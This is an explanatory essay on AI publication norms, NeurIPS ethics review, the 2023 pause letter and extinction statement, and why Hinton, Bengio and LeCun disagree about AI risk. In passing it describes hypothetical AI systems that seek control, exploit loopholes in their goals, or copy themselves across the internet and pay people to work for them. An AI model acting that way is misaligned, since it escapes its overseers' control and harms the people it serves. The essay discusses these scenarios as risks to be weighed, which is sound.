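In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research organisation was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before.

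OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other laboratories could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. In May it settled on a staged release and began sharing the larger versions privately with partners who studied misuse and defences.

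| 2019 | Version released (parameters) | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A report on the experiment and a model contract for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and give a rough measure of its size.

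CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that machine learning researchers were mostly critical, while people working on AI policy were largely pleased. Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, thought the risks were still very far away. She also told VentureBeat that secrecy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and would do little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

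In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that reproducing the full GPT-2 model would cost about $100,000. Delaying its release would therefore give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, much as a person who finds a security flaw warns the defenders before publishing it. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, though a few days later he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing and explained it badly.

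By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who also reproduced the model, made his version public. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, also built a copy and announced that he would release it in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy may have been weaker than the original, but he wrote in an addendum that releasing it would still undermine his message. Leahy had no contract with OpenAI, so his reversal is good evidence that an argument about responsibility could change what a researcher published.

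When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

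That last finding doesn't settle the argument. The danger may have been exaggerated, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By then other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The delay did more to set a precedent than to restrict access. In its August update, OpenAI named Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, as having explicitly adopted similar approaches. But a staged release can be hard to carry out. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman recounts that Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the model itself in 2022, but the model leaked after twelve days.

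### NeurIPS makes it a rule

In February 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS told authors to include a statement of their work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes the call as also letting the conference reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". A poor statement alone would not be enough to get a paper rejected. Quartz credits Hecht with helping to lay the groundwork for the requirement, which closely resembles his proposal. But the organisers had seen the same public criticism of technology companies as Hecht, and might have acted without him.

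The announcement set off an argument on Twitter. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of its broader impact. Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, offered his own career as an example. He had created YOLO, a fast and very popular system for finding objects in images. In Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), Redmon explains that he enjoyed computer vision but gave it up because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Grosse thought predicting social effects was difficult enough to leave to specialists. Redmon called it a really bad argument that researchers need not think about consequences because doing so is hard and other people can do it.

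Redmon had already stopped his research when the NeurIPS rule led him to announce his decision. His doubts went back at least to 2018, when he told Axios that a member of the military had approached him at a conference, excited about using his algorithm on drone footage. After that encounter, he added a note to a YOLO paper about researchers' duty to consider harm. Other researchers continued the work after he left and released a fourth version of YOLO in April 2020. Redmon believed that facial recognition would never have been built if enough researchers had thought about its consequences. Like Wiener's refusal, this kind of restraint can prevent a technology only if enough researchers take part.

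NeurIPS also began sending some papers to ethics reviewers. In 2020 it sent only papers that had strong technical reviews and that a reviewer had flagged for an ethical concern. Thirteen papers met both conditions, according to the organisers' account quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021). From 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, whatever its technical merit.

| Year | Papers flagged | Outcomes the organisers reported |
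|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 sent for ethics review | 4 rejected, 7 accepted if the authors made changes |
| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted if the authors made changes |
| 2022 | 474 of 10,858 | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | None |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 include a separate track for papers about datasets. The 2021 row excludes that track, in which the organisers flagged ten papers that year and rejected one, partly on ethical grounds.

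The organisers did not want to stop many papers. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues call the reviews "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. In 2021 the organisers accepted eight papers on condition of changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected a ninth because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

Reviewers also disagreed about which papers raised a problem. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees to test consistency. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced less than one match, so the flags were not purely random, but whether a paper got an ethics review depended mostly on who read it. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were poorly presented. Others missed papers on surveillance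 and on generating faces or voices, which the organisers later found by searching for keywords. Even when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised an ethical issue.

The NeurIPS organisers took a fall in the share of flagged papers, from 4.37 per cent in 2022 to 3.77 per cent in 2023, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the published figures support this only weakly. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason, and 80 of the 362 main-track flags came without one. The 2023 form required a reason. Excluding the unexplained flags, the main-track rate rose from about 2.7 to 3.2 per cent.

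### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and asked authors to complete a checklist instead. The checklist covers reproducibility, ethics and effects on society, and does not count towards the page limit. According to the NeurIPS guidelines, the organisers reject papers without a checklist before review. A code of ethics followed, in draft in 2022 and final form in 2023.

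Both the checklist and the code were still in force in 2025 and 2026. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and add a short justification. These justifications can vary in how much they offer a reader. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to check whether research is reproducible, includes a completed checklist. Its authors wrote that they had "reviewed and followed" the code of ethics, which gives readers nothing to check. They answered the question on broader impacts by pointing to a discussion of what their tool might do to peer review, which readers can look up and judge. NeurIPS also still uses ethics reviewers. Its call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026) says that flagged papers are not publicly labeled, and that authors whose papers are accepted may choose whether to publish their ethics reviews.

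The checklist spread further than the statement. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, says its checklist is largely based on the NeurIPS one from 2021. This is unusually direct evidence of influence. Since the 2025 EMNLP conference, ACL Rolling Review has published authors' answers with their papers, as *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced. Other researchers can therefore catch careless or false answers that the reviewers missed.

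### Did the research change, or only the paperwork?

Hecht hoped the rule would change what people chose to study. He told Quartz that having to describe the negative effects of their work "over and over again" would probably affect people's decisions. That would require authors to think about harm early enough to change course and to believe that somebody cared what they wrote.

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed researchers about the new requirement to write broader impact statements. More than 75 per cent of those who had submitted papers thought reviewers had ignored the statements completely, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Researchers in industry and in universities found the statements about equally hard to write.

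The statements often discussed familiar technical matters. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research* (2021), Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 and sorted the effects they described into themes. Some themes were social, such as privacy, labour, bias and the environment. Others were accuracy, efficiency, robustness and interpretability, which machine learning papers discuss anyway. An author could write that a faster algorithm will make systems more efficient without learning much about society. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested giving authors guidance on how to connect a technical contribution to its social consequences, and encouraging them to write the statement early. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from 2020 so that others could compare them by subject, country and type of employer.

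Timing is probably the bigger weakness. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed computer scientists about how they anticipate the unintended consequences of their research. In a later summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the team says computer scientists usually think about harm in hindsight, when it is too late to change direction, and often because a conference has asked for an ethics statement. By then they have chosen a problem, collected data and spent months on experiments.

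Stanford tried to fix this by asking the questions before a project began. Its Ethics and Society Review, described in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), requires researchers to consider a project's risks before they can receive certain university grants. Control over funding, as with the NIH and recombinant DNA research, gives a university much more influence over the choice of project than a conference has, but only over researchers who need the grant. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) say in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind all cited the NeurIPS reviews as an impetus for their own. Luccioni and colleagues ran the NeurIPS process and had reason to think well of it, but if they are right, its largest effect may have been outside the conference.

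The rules changed some research. Authors removed problematic datasets, ran extra experiments and restricted access to code or data because ethics reviewers told them to. Most of the problems were concrete and had a known remedy, such as missing consent or the use of a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. There is much less evidence that the rules changed which subjects people studied, and none of these studies tracked what authors worked on next. So the rules probably improved the handling of data and made more authors mention harm, but left the direction of the field much as it was. Hecht and colleagues had predicted that some authors would write boilerplate, and thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

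### Companies publish less

Conference rules apply only to work that researchers submit, and frontier companies now keep more of their work private. Some of this secrecy began as caution. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing, and Axios reported in February 2019 that Google would consider the potential harms of its AI research before releasing it. But a company that checks papers for danger can use the same process to block papers that embarrass it, and Google was later suspected of this in its dispute with Timnit Gebru.

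By 2023 companies were openly giving commercial reasons too. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published that March, left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason then, though he expected safety to matter more later. In May The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months to protect its lead.

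A company can withhold its work for safety or for profit, so its stated reason is weak evidence of its motive. What it withholds, and from whom, is more informative. OpenAI at first restricted the GPT-2 model, which a spammer would need, but shared it with people studying defences and released it nine months later. This fits a concern about misuse, although it also fits critics' suspicion that OpenAI wanted attention. With GPT-4, OpenAI sold access to the model but kept secret how it was built. That secrecy doesn't stop paying customers from misusing the model, but it does hinder competitors.

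A researcher who fears a race to build dangerous systems might want to keep the methods secret, because publishing them would help every other company go faster. This is a real safety argument, but it is also very convenient for a company with a lead to protect. It doesn't apply to research on how to make models safe, which rivals ought to have. OpenAI drew the same distinction in its charter. It expected to publish less in general, but said that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

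## Why did some leading researchers begin to warn the public in 2023 while others did not?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, in November 2022, and in March 2023 it released a stronger model, GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio had called extinction scenarios science fiction in 2018, but by July 2023 he was describing them to the US Senate. Geoffrey Hinton had already left Google to talk about them in public. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for their work on deep learning, thought both men were wrong.

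### Two statements, a resignation and a Senate hearing

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signers also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm caused by AI. OpenAI had written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signers argued that such review was already needed.

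Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signers first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Somebody shared it online before the planned release, and pranksters added false names, so the institute had to check signatures more strictly. Its website now shows 31,810 signatures.

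On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said he had not wished to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. MIT Sloan reported that he also gave his age, 75, as part of the reason. He had no particular complaint about Google, which he said "has acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

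On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported that day, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for its brevity: people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted each worried expert to know how many others shared that concern.

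| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority |
| Who should act | Laboratories, then governments if laboratories refuse | Not specified |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control | Extinction |
| Prominent signers | Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
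| Prominent absentees | Hinton, LeCun, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | LeCun and Meta's other leaders |

A chief executive could sign the May statement without changing anything at the company, but following the March letter would have meant stopping work on its next model. By signing the May statement, the heads of the leading laboratories therefore showed that they were willing to call the risk serious in public, but not that they would accept a limit on their own work.

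Hinton had a different reason for signing the other statement but not the pause letter. He shared the fear behind the letter but did not believe in its remedy. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that "China's not going to stop developing it for six months". He compared the urge to stop AI to a patient's first wish to have a cancer cut out, which is sometimes a fantasy.

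Bengio believed in more of the remedies, and he acted as what Pielke calls an issue advocate. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), he told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that governments could influence who has access to powerful systems, how reliably the systems do what people intend, how capable they are, and how much they can affect the world. He asked for faster regulation, including a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe, and for much more safety research. He also proposed secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defences against rogue AI.

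### What the signers of the pause letter believed

News reports often treated the signers of the pause letter as people who feared extinction. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, offering a half-hour interview or a written questionnaire. Thirty-seven people contributed, and the students spoke with 21 of them. The group ranged from retired academics to chief executives and lived on five continents.

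Almost none of these signers had much hope that the letter would lead to a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signer had not read all of it.

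The signatories wanted the letter to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would give companies a justification for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, because "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Others hoped to correct public misconceptions about AI. The signatories all believed companies were moving too fast, and none thought the free market could manage AI by itself.

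Their worries were mostly about things that were already happening or soon could. Vardi expected a flood of better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, feared that criminals would clone voices to stage false kidnappings. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), objected that civil engineers do not build a new kind of bridge and let the public test it. James Koppel and Alessandro Perilli, who had both signed a letter asking OpenAI to stop, held views at opposite extremes. Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

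Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is very small and biased. About a quarter of the people they wrote to answered, and signers who felt misunderstood may have been the most eager to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no laboratory would pause, so signers could easily say they had never expected a pause. We can't infer from the study what share of all the signers feared extinction. It does show that people could sign the letter while thinking the extinction scenario far-fetched, and that some people use an open letter to draw attention to a concern without endorsing the letter's wording.

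A person could have both kinds of worry. Barto talked to the students about propaganda, chatbots that invent facts, and machines that pursue the wrong objective. A few weeks later, he also signed the extinction statement.

### How Hinton and Bengio explained themselves

Hinton's argument started from hardware. In his last years at Google he tried to design AI for analog chips, in which the strength of each connection between artificial neurons would be a physical property of the chip. He thought such a machine might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt. But nobody could copy what it had learned to another machine, so the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. In a digital system the connection strengths are numbers, which can be copied. Ten thousand copies of the system can each learn something different and then share all of it, and the knowledge survives the loss of any one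 computer. Hinton told Rothman that he had come to think, with regret, that digital intelligence might be the more powerful kind.

GPT-4 seemed to confirm this. Hinton estimated that it had at most a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He inferred that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. He also asked ChatGPT to explain a pun he had made about Fox News and an "oxy moron", and was struck that it found both the insult and the reference to the drug OxyContin. One joke is weak evidence, but it supported his existing belief that a system cannot become really good at predicting the next word without understanding what people are saying.

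He then followed the familiar argument from instrumental convergence, that a system would seek control because control helps achieve almost any goal, and said nobody knew how to prevent this. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but now he thought they were close.

Bengio gave a more detailed account in his August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He writes that he followed Russell's argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI still seemed decades or centuries away, and probably very different from existing systems, so he saw little that anyone could do about its safety. He was glad that some people were studying the problem, but he carried on with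 his own research.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by what it got right. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought was missing, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He had spent two years on his own method for adding this ability. These facts led him to cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

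Bengio did not enjoy this. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him comparing it to learning that you have been building a bomb when you thought you had been acting well all your life. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an essay from June, he says he would really like somebody to convince him that there is no need to worry.

### Which causes fit the cases?

Surprise at the new models explains well when some researchers began campaigning, but many who did not campaign were surprised too. Bengio had known Russell's argument for about four years, but it changed his work only after he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. At a panel held later in 2023 by CBMM, an MIT centre for research on intelligence, Demis Hassabis recalled that five years earlier the speakers would have argued about how machines could learn abstract concepts without a body or a simulated world. Training on internet data turned out to be one way.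 Hassabis signed the extinction statement and continued to run Google DeepMind.

Shorter forecasts have the same weakness as an explanation. Bengio told the Senate that all three Turing Award winners, including LeCun, now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He also said that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably known already, whereas he and LeCun thought something was still missing in reasoning. Bengio therefore sided with LeCun on the main technical question but shared Hinton's view of the danger. This is Bengio's account, and LeCun sounded more skeptical when he spoke for himself. Even so, researchers could evidently expect human-level AI within twenty years without fearing it.

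The three men's positions closely match their employment, but employment probably doesn't fully explain them. Hinton spoke out on leaving Google, LeCun worked for Meta, and Bengio was the only one who had never taken a job with a technology giant, as O'Brien (2023) points out in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. Yet Bengio was just as independent in 2018, when he dismissed the danger, and Hinton voiced doubts about human control in 2015, while working for Google. Leaving Google probably made Hinton more outspoken, and it may explain why he waited until May 2023.

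The example of respected colleagues influenced researchers' decisions to go public more than their beliefs. Bengio credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May with explaining why human-level machines would soon become superhuman. Computers exchange knowledge vastly faster than people, who convey about 39 bits a second in speech. But Bengio had already signed the pause letter in March. Another signer, Baeza-Yates, rejected the letter's reasoning, but he said that the main names on it gave it a chance of public impact, which was a reason to add his own.

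Bengio emphasizes personal reflection. He writes that people want to see their work as good, so they brush aside the thought that it might be destructive, and that he often thinks of his grandchild, then 20 months old. This explanation is believable and unusually frank, but it is hard to test, because anyone can attribute an opponent's view to self-deception. Bengio acknowledges that his own judgement may be biased too. Memories of such changes also shift. In May Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. By November he had sent one journalist a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien" and was telling Rothman that he had no regrets.

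Some researchers most likely began to warn the public because the new models made a familiar argument seem urgent, and their independence then made it easier to act on. With so few people to compare, nobody can cleanly separate these causes.

### Why LeCun was not persuaded

LeCun declined to sign the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. That spring he predicted that intelligent machines would bring "a new renaissance for humanity". He still denied that intelligence leads to a desire to dominate, and added that the smartest humans are not the ones in charge. He told Rothman that it would be relatively easy to design AI systems whose objectives match ours.

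Hinton replies that control is useful even to a machine that has no wish to dominate. Rothman illustrates this with the spiders that had covered the windows of Hinton's cottage with webs, expanding their territory without wanting power over anyone. The example answers LeCun's point about motives, but a designer might still be able to build a system whose objectives rule out such behaviour. Bengio doubts this, and in his testimony he compares a goal given to an AI to a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. People usually close a loophole after somebody has exploited it, and with a superhuman system they might get few chances to do so.

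LeCun also thought the worried leaders of AI companies had a superiority complex. In the autumn of 2023 Andrew Ng accused large companies of lying about some risks to shut out competition. LeCun replied that he had not used the word "lying". VentureBeat reported that he believed some of these leaders were really afraid, but were wrong to think that superhuman AI was very near and that it was fine for them to build it but not for the general public. He wanted companies to publish their models openly. Elsewhere he was harsher. A video script by jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as calling people who warned of severe and imminent danger "professional scaremongers" and saying that those terrified of human-level AI rarely build AI models. By June 2023 the second remark described the field poorly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)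 pointed out that signers of the extinction statement included Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, and David Silver, a creator of the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

The three laureates had watched the same systems improve, knew one another's arguments, and remained friends. They disagreed about whether people would be able to control machines more capable than themselves, which they could not learn from the models of 2023. Bengio concedes that nobody has any experience with such machines from which to work out what is safe, so researchers have to decide what counts as caution. He recalls that in 1939 Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. LeCun sides with Fermi, and Bengio with Szilard. Expertise in neural networks helps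 researchers estimate the risk, but it doesn't help them decide who should bear the burden of proof.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He regards language models as a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. His examples in 2023 were a teenager learning to drive in twenty hours and a cat working out how to jump onto a shelf. Language models have since become so strong at mathematics and programming that "dead end" is hard to defend for intellectual work, though his examples were always physical. He still rejects the warnings of catastrophe, so his opinion did not depend on his job at Meta, but his company's prospects now depend on his being right about language models.

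### The objection that present harms were passed over

The pause letter's first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, all four rejected the letter in a joint reply. They argued that harm from AI comes from the choices of the people and companies that deploy it, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention away from those people and companies. They wanted regulators to require transparency, hold companies accountable and stop the exploitation of workers. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cites, objected that AI can make existing dangers worse without coming close to human intelligence.

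Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after Gebru lost her job there in 2020. She considered it "a privilege" to worry about something further off and skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, which were already hurting people. Hinton said in a television interview that week that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines taking over. He is right about which danger is larger if his forecast is right, but that doesn't address Mitchell's complaint about his silence. She and Gebru had raised concerns while working at Google, with far less protection than he had.

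Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, made a similar complaint. By 2023 he ran the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested. He told O'Brien that talk of AI launching nuclear weapons harmed "real pragmatic policy efforts". But Gomez wanted calmer discussion of his industry's products, while Gebru and Mitchell wanted much tougher scrutiny of them.

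The organisers of both statements said they also cared about present harms. The Future of Life Institute called bias, misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated economic power serious problems, and noted that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said governments should deal with misuse and misinformation while also preparing for the larger risk. Bengio had already worked for years on discrimination and autonomous weapons.

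These replies show that a person can hold both concerns, but the objection was really about whether the public and legislators can attend to both. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because such experiments cannot measure how legislators divide their time or where funders send their money.

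The critics also argued that calling a product a mind that may outsmart humanity makes it sound more impressive than it is, and makes the company sound less responsible for what the product does. The institute answered that GPT-4 was already competitive with people at many tasks, and that if human-level AI was possible, the consequences would be too large to ignore. Progress in the models since then has supported the institute's view of their capability. The critics' point about responsibility still stands, because a company chooses to train and sell a system however capable it is.

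Both critics have since taken positions that would severely restrict advanced AI. In a 2024 article, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to ideas with roots in eugenics. They argued that nobody can test a system meant to do everything, and that engineers should build tools for defined tasks instead. In 2025 Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Hinton and Bengio could accept much of Mitchell's argument, though it drew on the behaviour of existing products and made no claim about superintelligence. This overlap suggests that in 2023 the two camps disagreed more about whom to trust and what to stress than about what companies should be allowed to build.

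### Rapid progress without superintelligence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, also attacked the pause letter when it came out, under a headline that called its dangers "sci-fi". They have since developed a position that shares neither Hinton's alarm nor LeCun's confidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this progress will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly than the technology.

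Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their argument against the warners is better than Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, because they grant rapid progress but deny that a takeover follows.

Much depends on whether institutions must adopt AI before it can be used dangerously. A hospital may need years to reorganise itself around a new system. Bengio's testimony describes harms that don't require this kind of adoption, such as a criminal using AI to design a pathogen, or a superhuman system using internet access and a bank account to copy itself to other computers and pay people to work for it. If those harms are realistic, slow adoption offers little protection, though society has longer to prepare if such open-ended tasks remain much harder for AI than mathematics or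 programming. Bengio also asked for investment in defences, so the two sides could agree on a good deal of spending.

The researchers disagree more about whether to stop development. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute lists 134,015 signatures. Bengio and Hinton both signed, though two years earlier Hinton had not signed a call for a six-month pause because he thought it was too unrealistic.

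## Do the best-known researchers speak for the field?

More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement when it came out in May 2023. The list of signatures gives no information about the views of other researchers, who may have disagreed, never seen the text, or not wanted to sign anything. Surveys at least reach people who have not volunteered an opinion in public. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year.

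The older surveys predate most of the systems people now argue about, but they include the most detailed questions on policy. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, whom they trusted and what work they would refuse. A few months before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). AI Impacts ran nearly identical surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the last two.

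*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the newer surveys, from the summer of 2024. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) put arguments about catastrophe to a much smaller group.

| Survey | When | Whom they tried to reach | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | 3,030 authors from two conferences | 524 | 17% |
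| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 6,323 language researchers | 327 | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Summer 2022 | Authors from two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 99,516 authors of online papers | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 | 10% |

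O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which includes everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from 4.3 per cent of the people they invited. Michael and colleagues advertised on Twitter and handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, which may be why 58 per cent of their respondents were in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of members of the field's main association.

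### What if the people who didn't answer disagree?

A low response rate distorts a result only if the people who did not answer the survey think differently from those who did. Suppose a share *r* of the people contacted respond, and a share *p* of the respondents agree with some statement. The share of everyone contacted who agree is then between *rp*, if no nonrespondents agree, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do.

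In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 524 of 3,030 people responded, so the response rate, *r*, is 0.173. Of those who responded, 68 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, so *p* is 0.68.

- Lowest possible share: 0.173 × 0.68 = 0.118
- Highest possible share: 0.118 + 0.827 = 0.945

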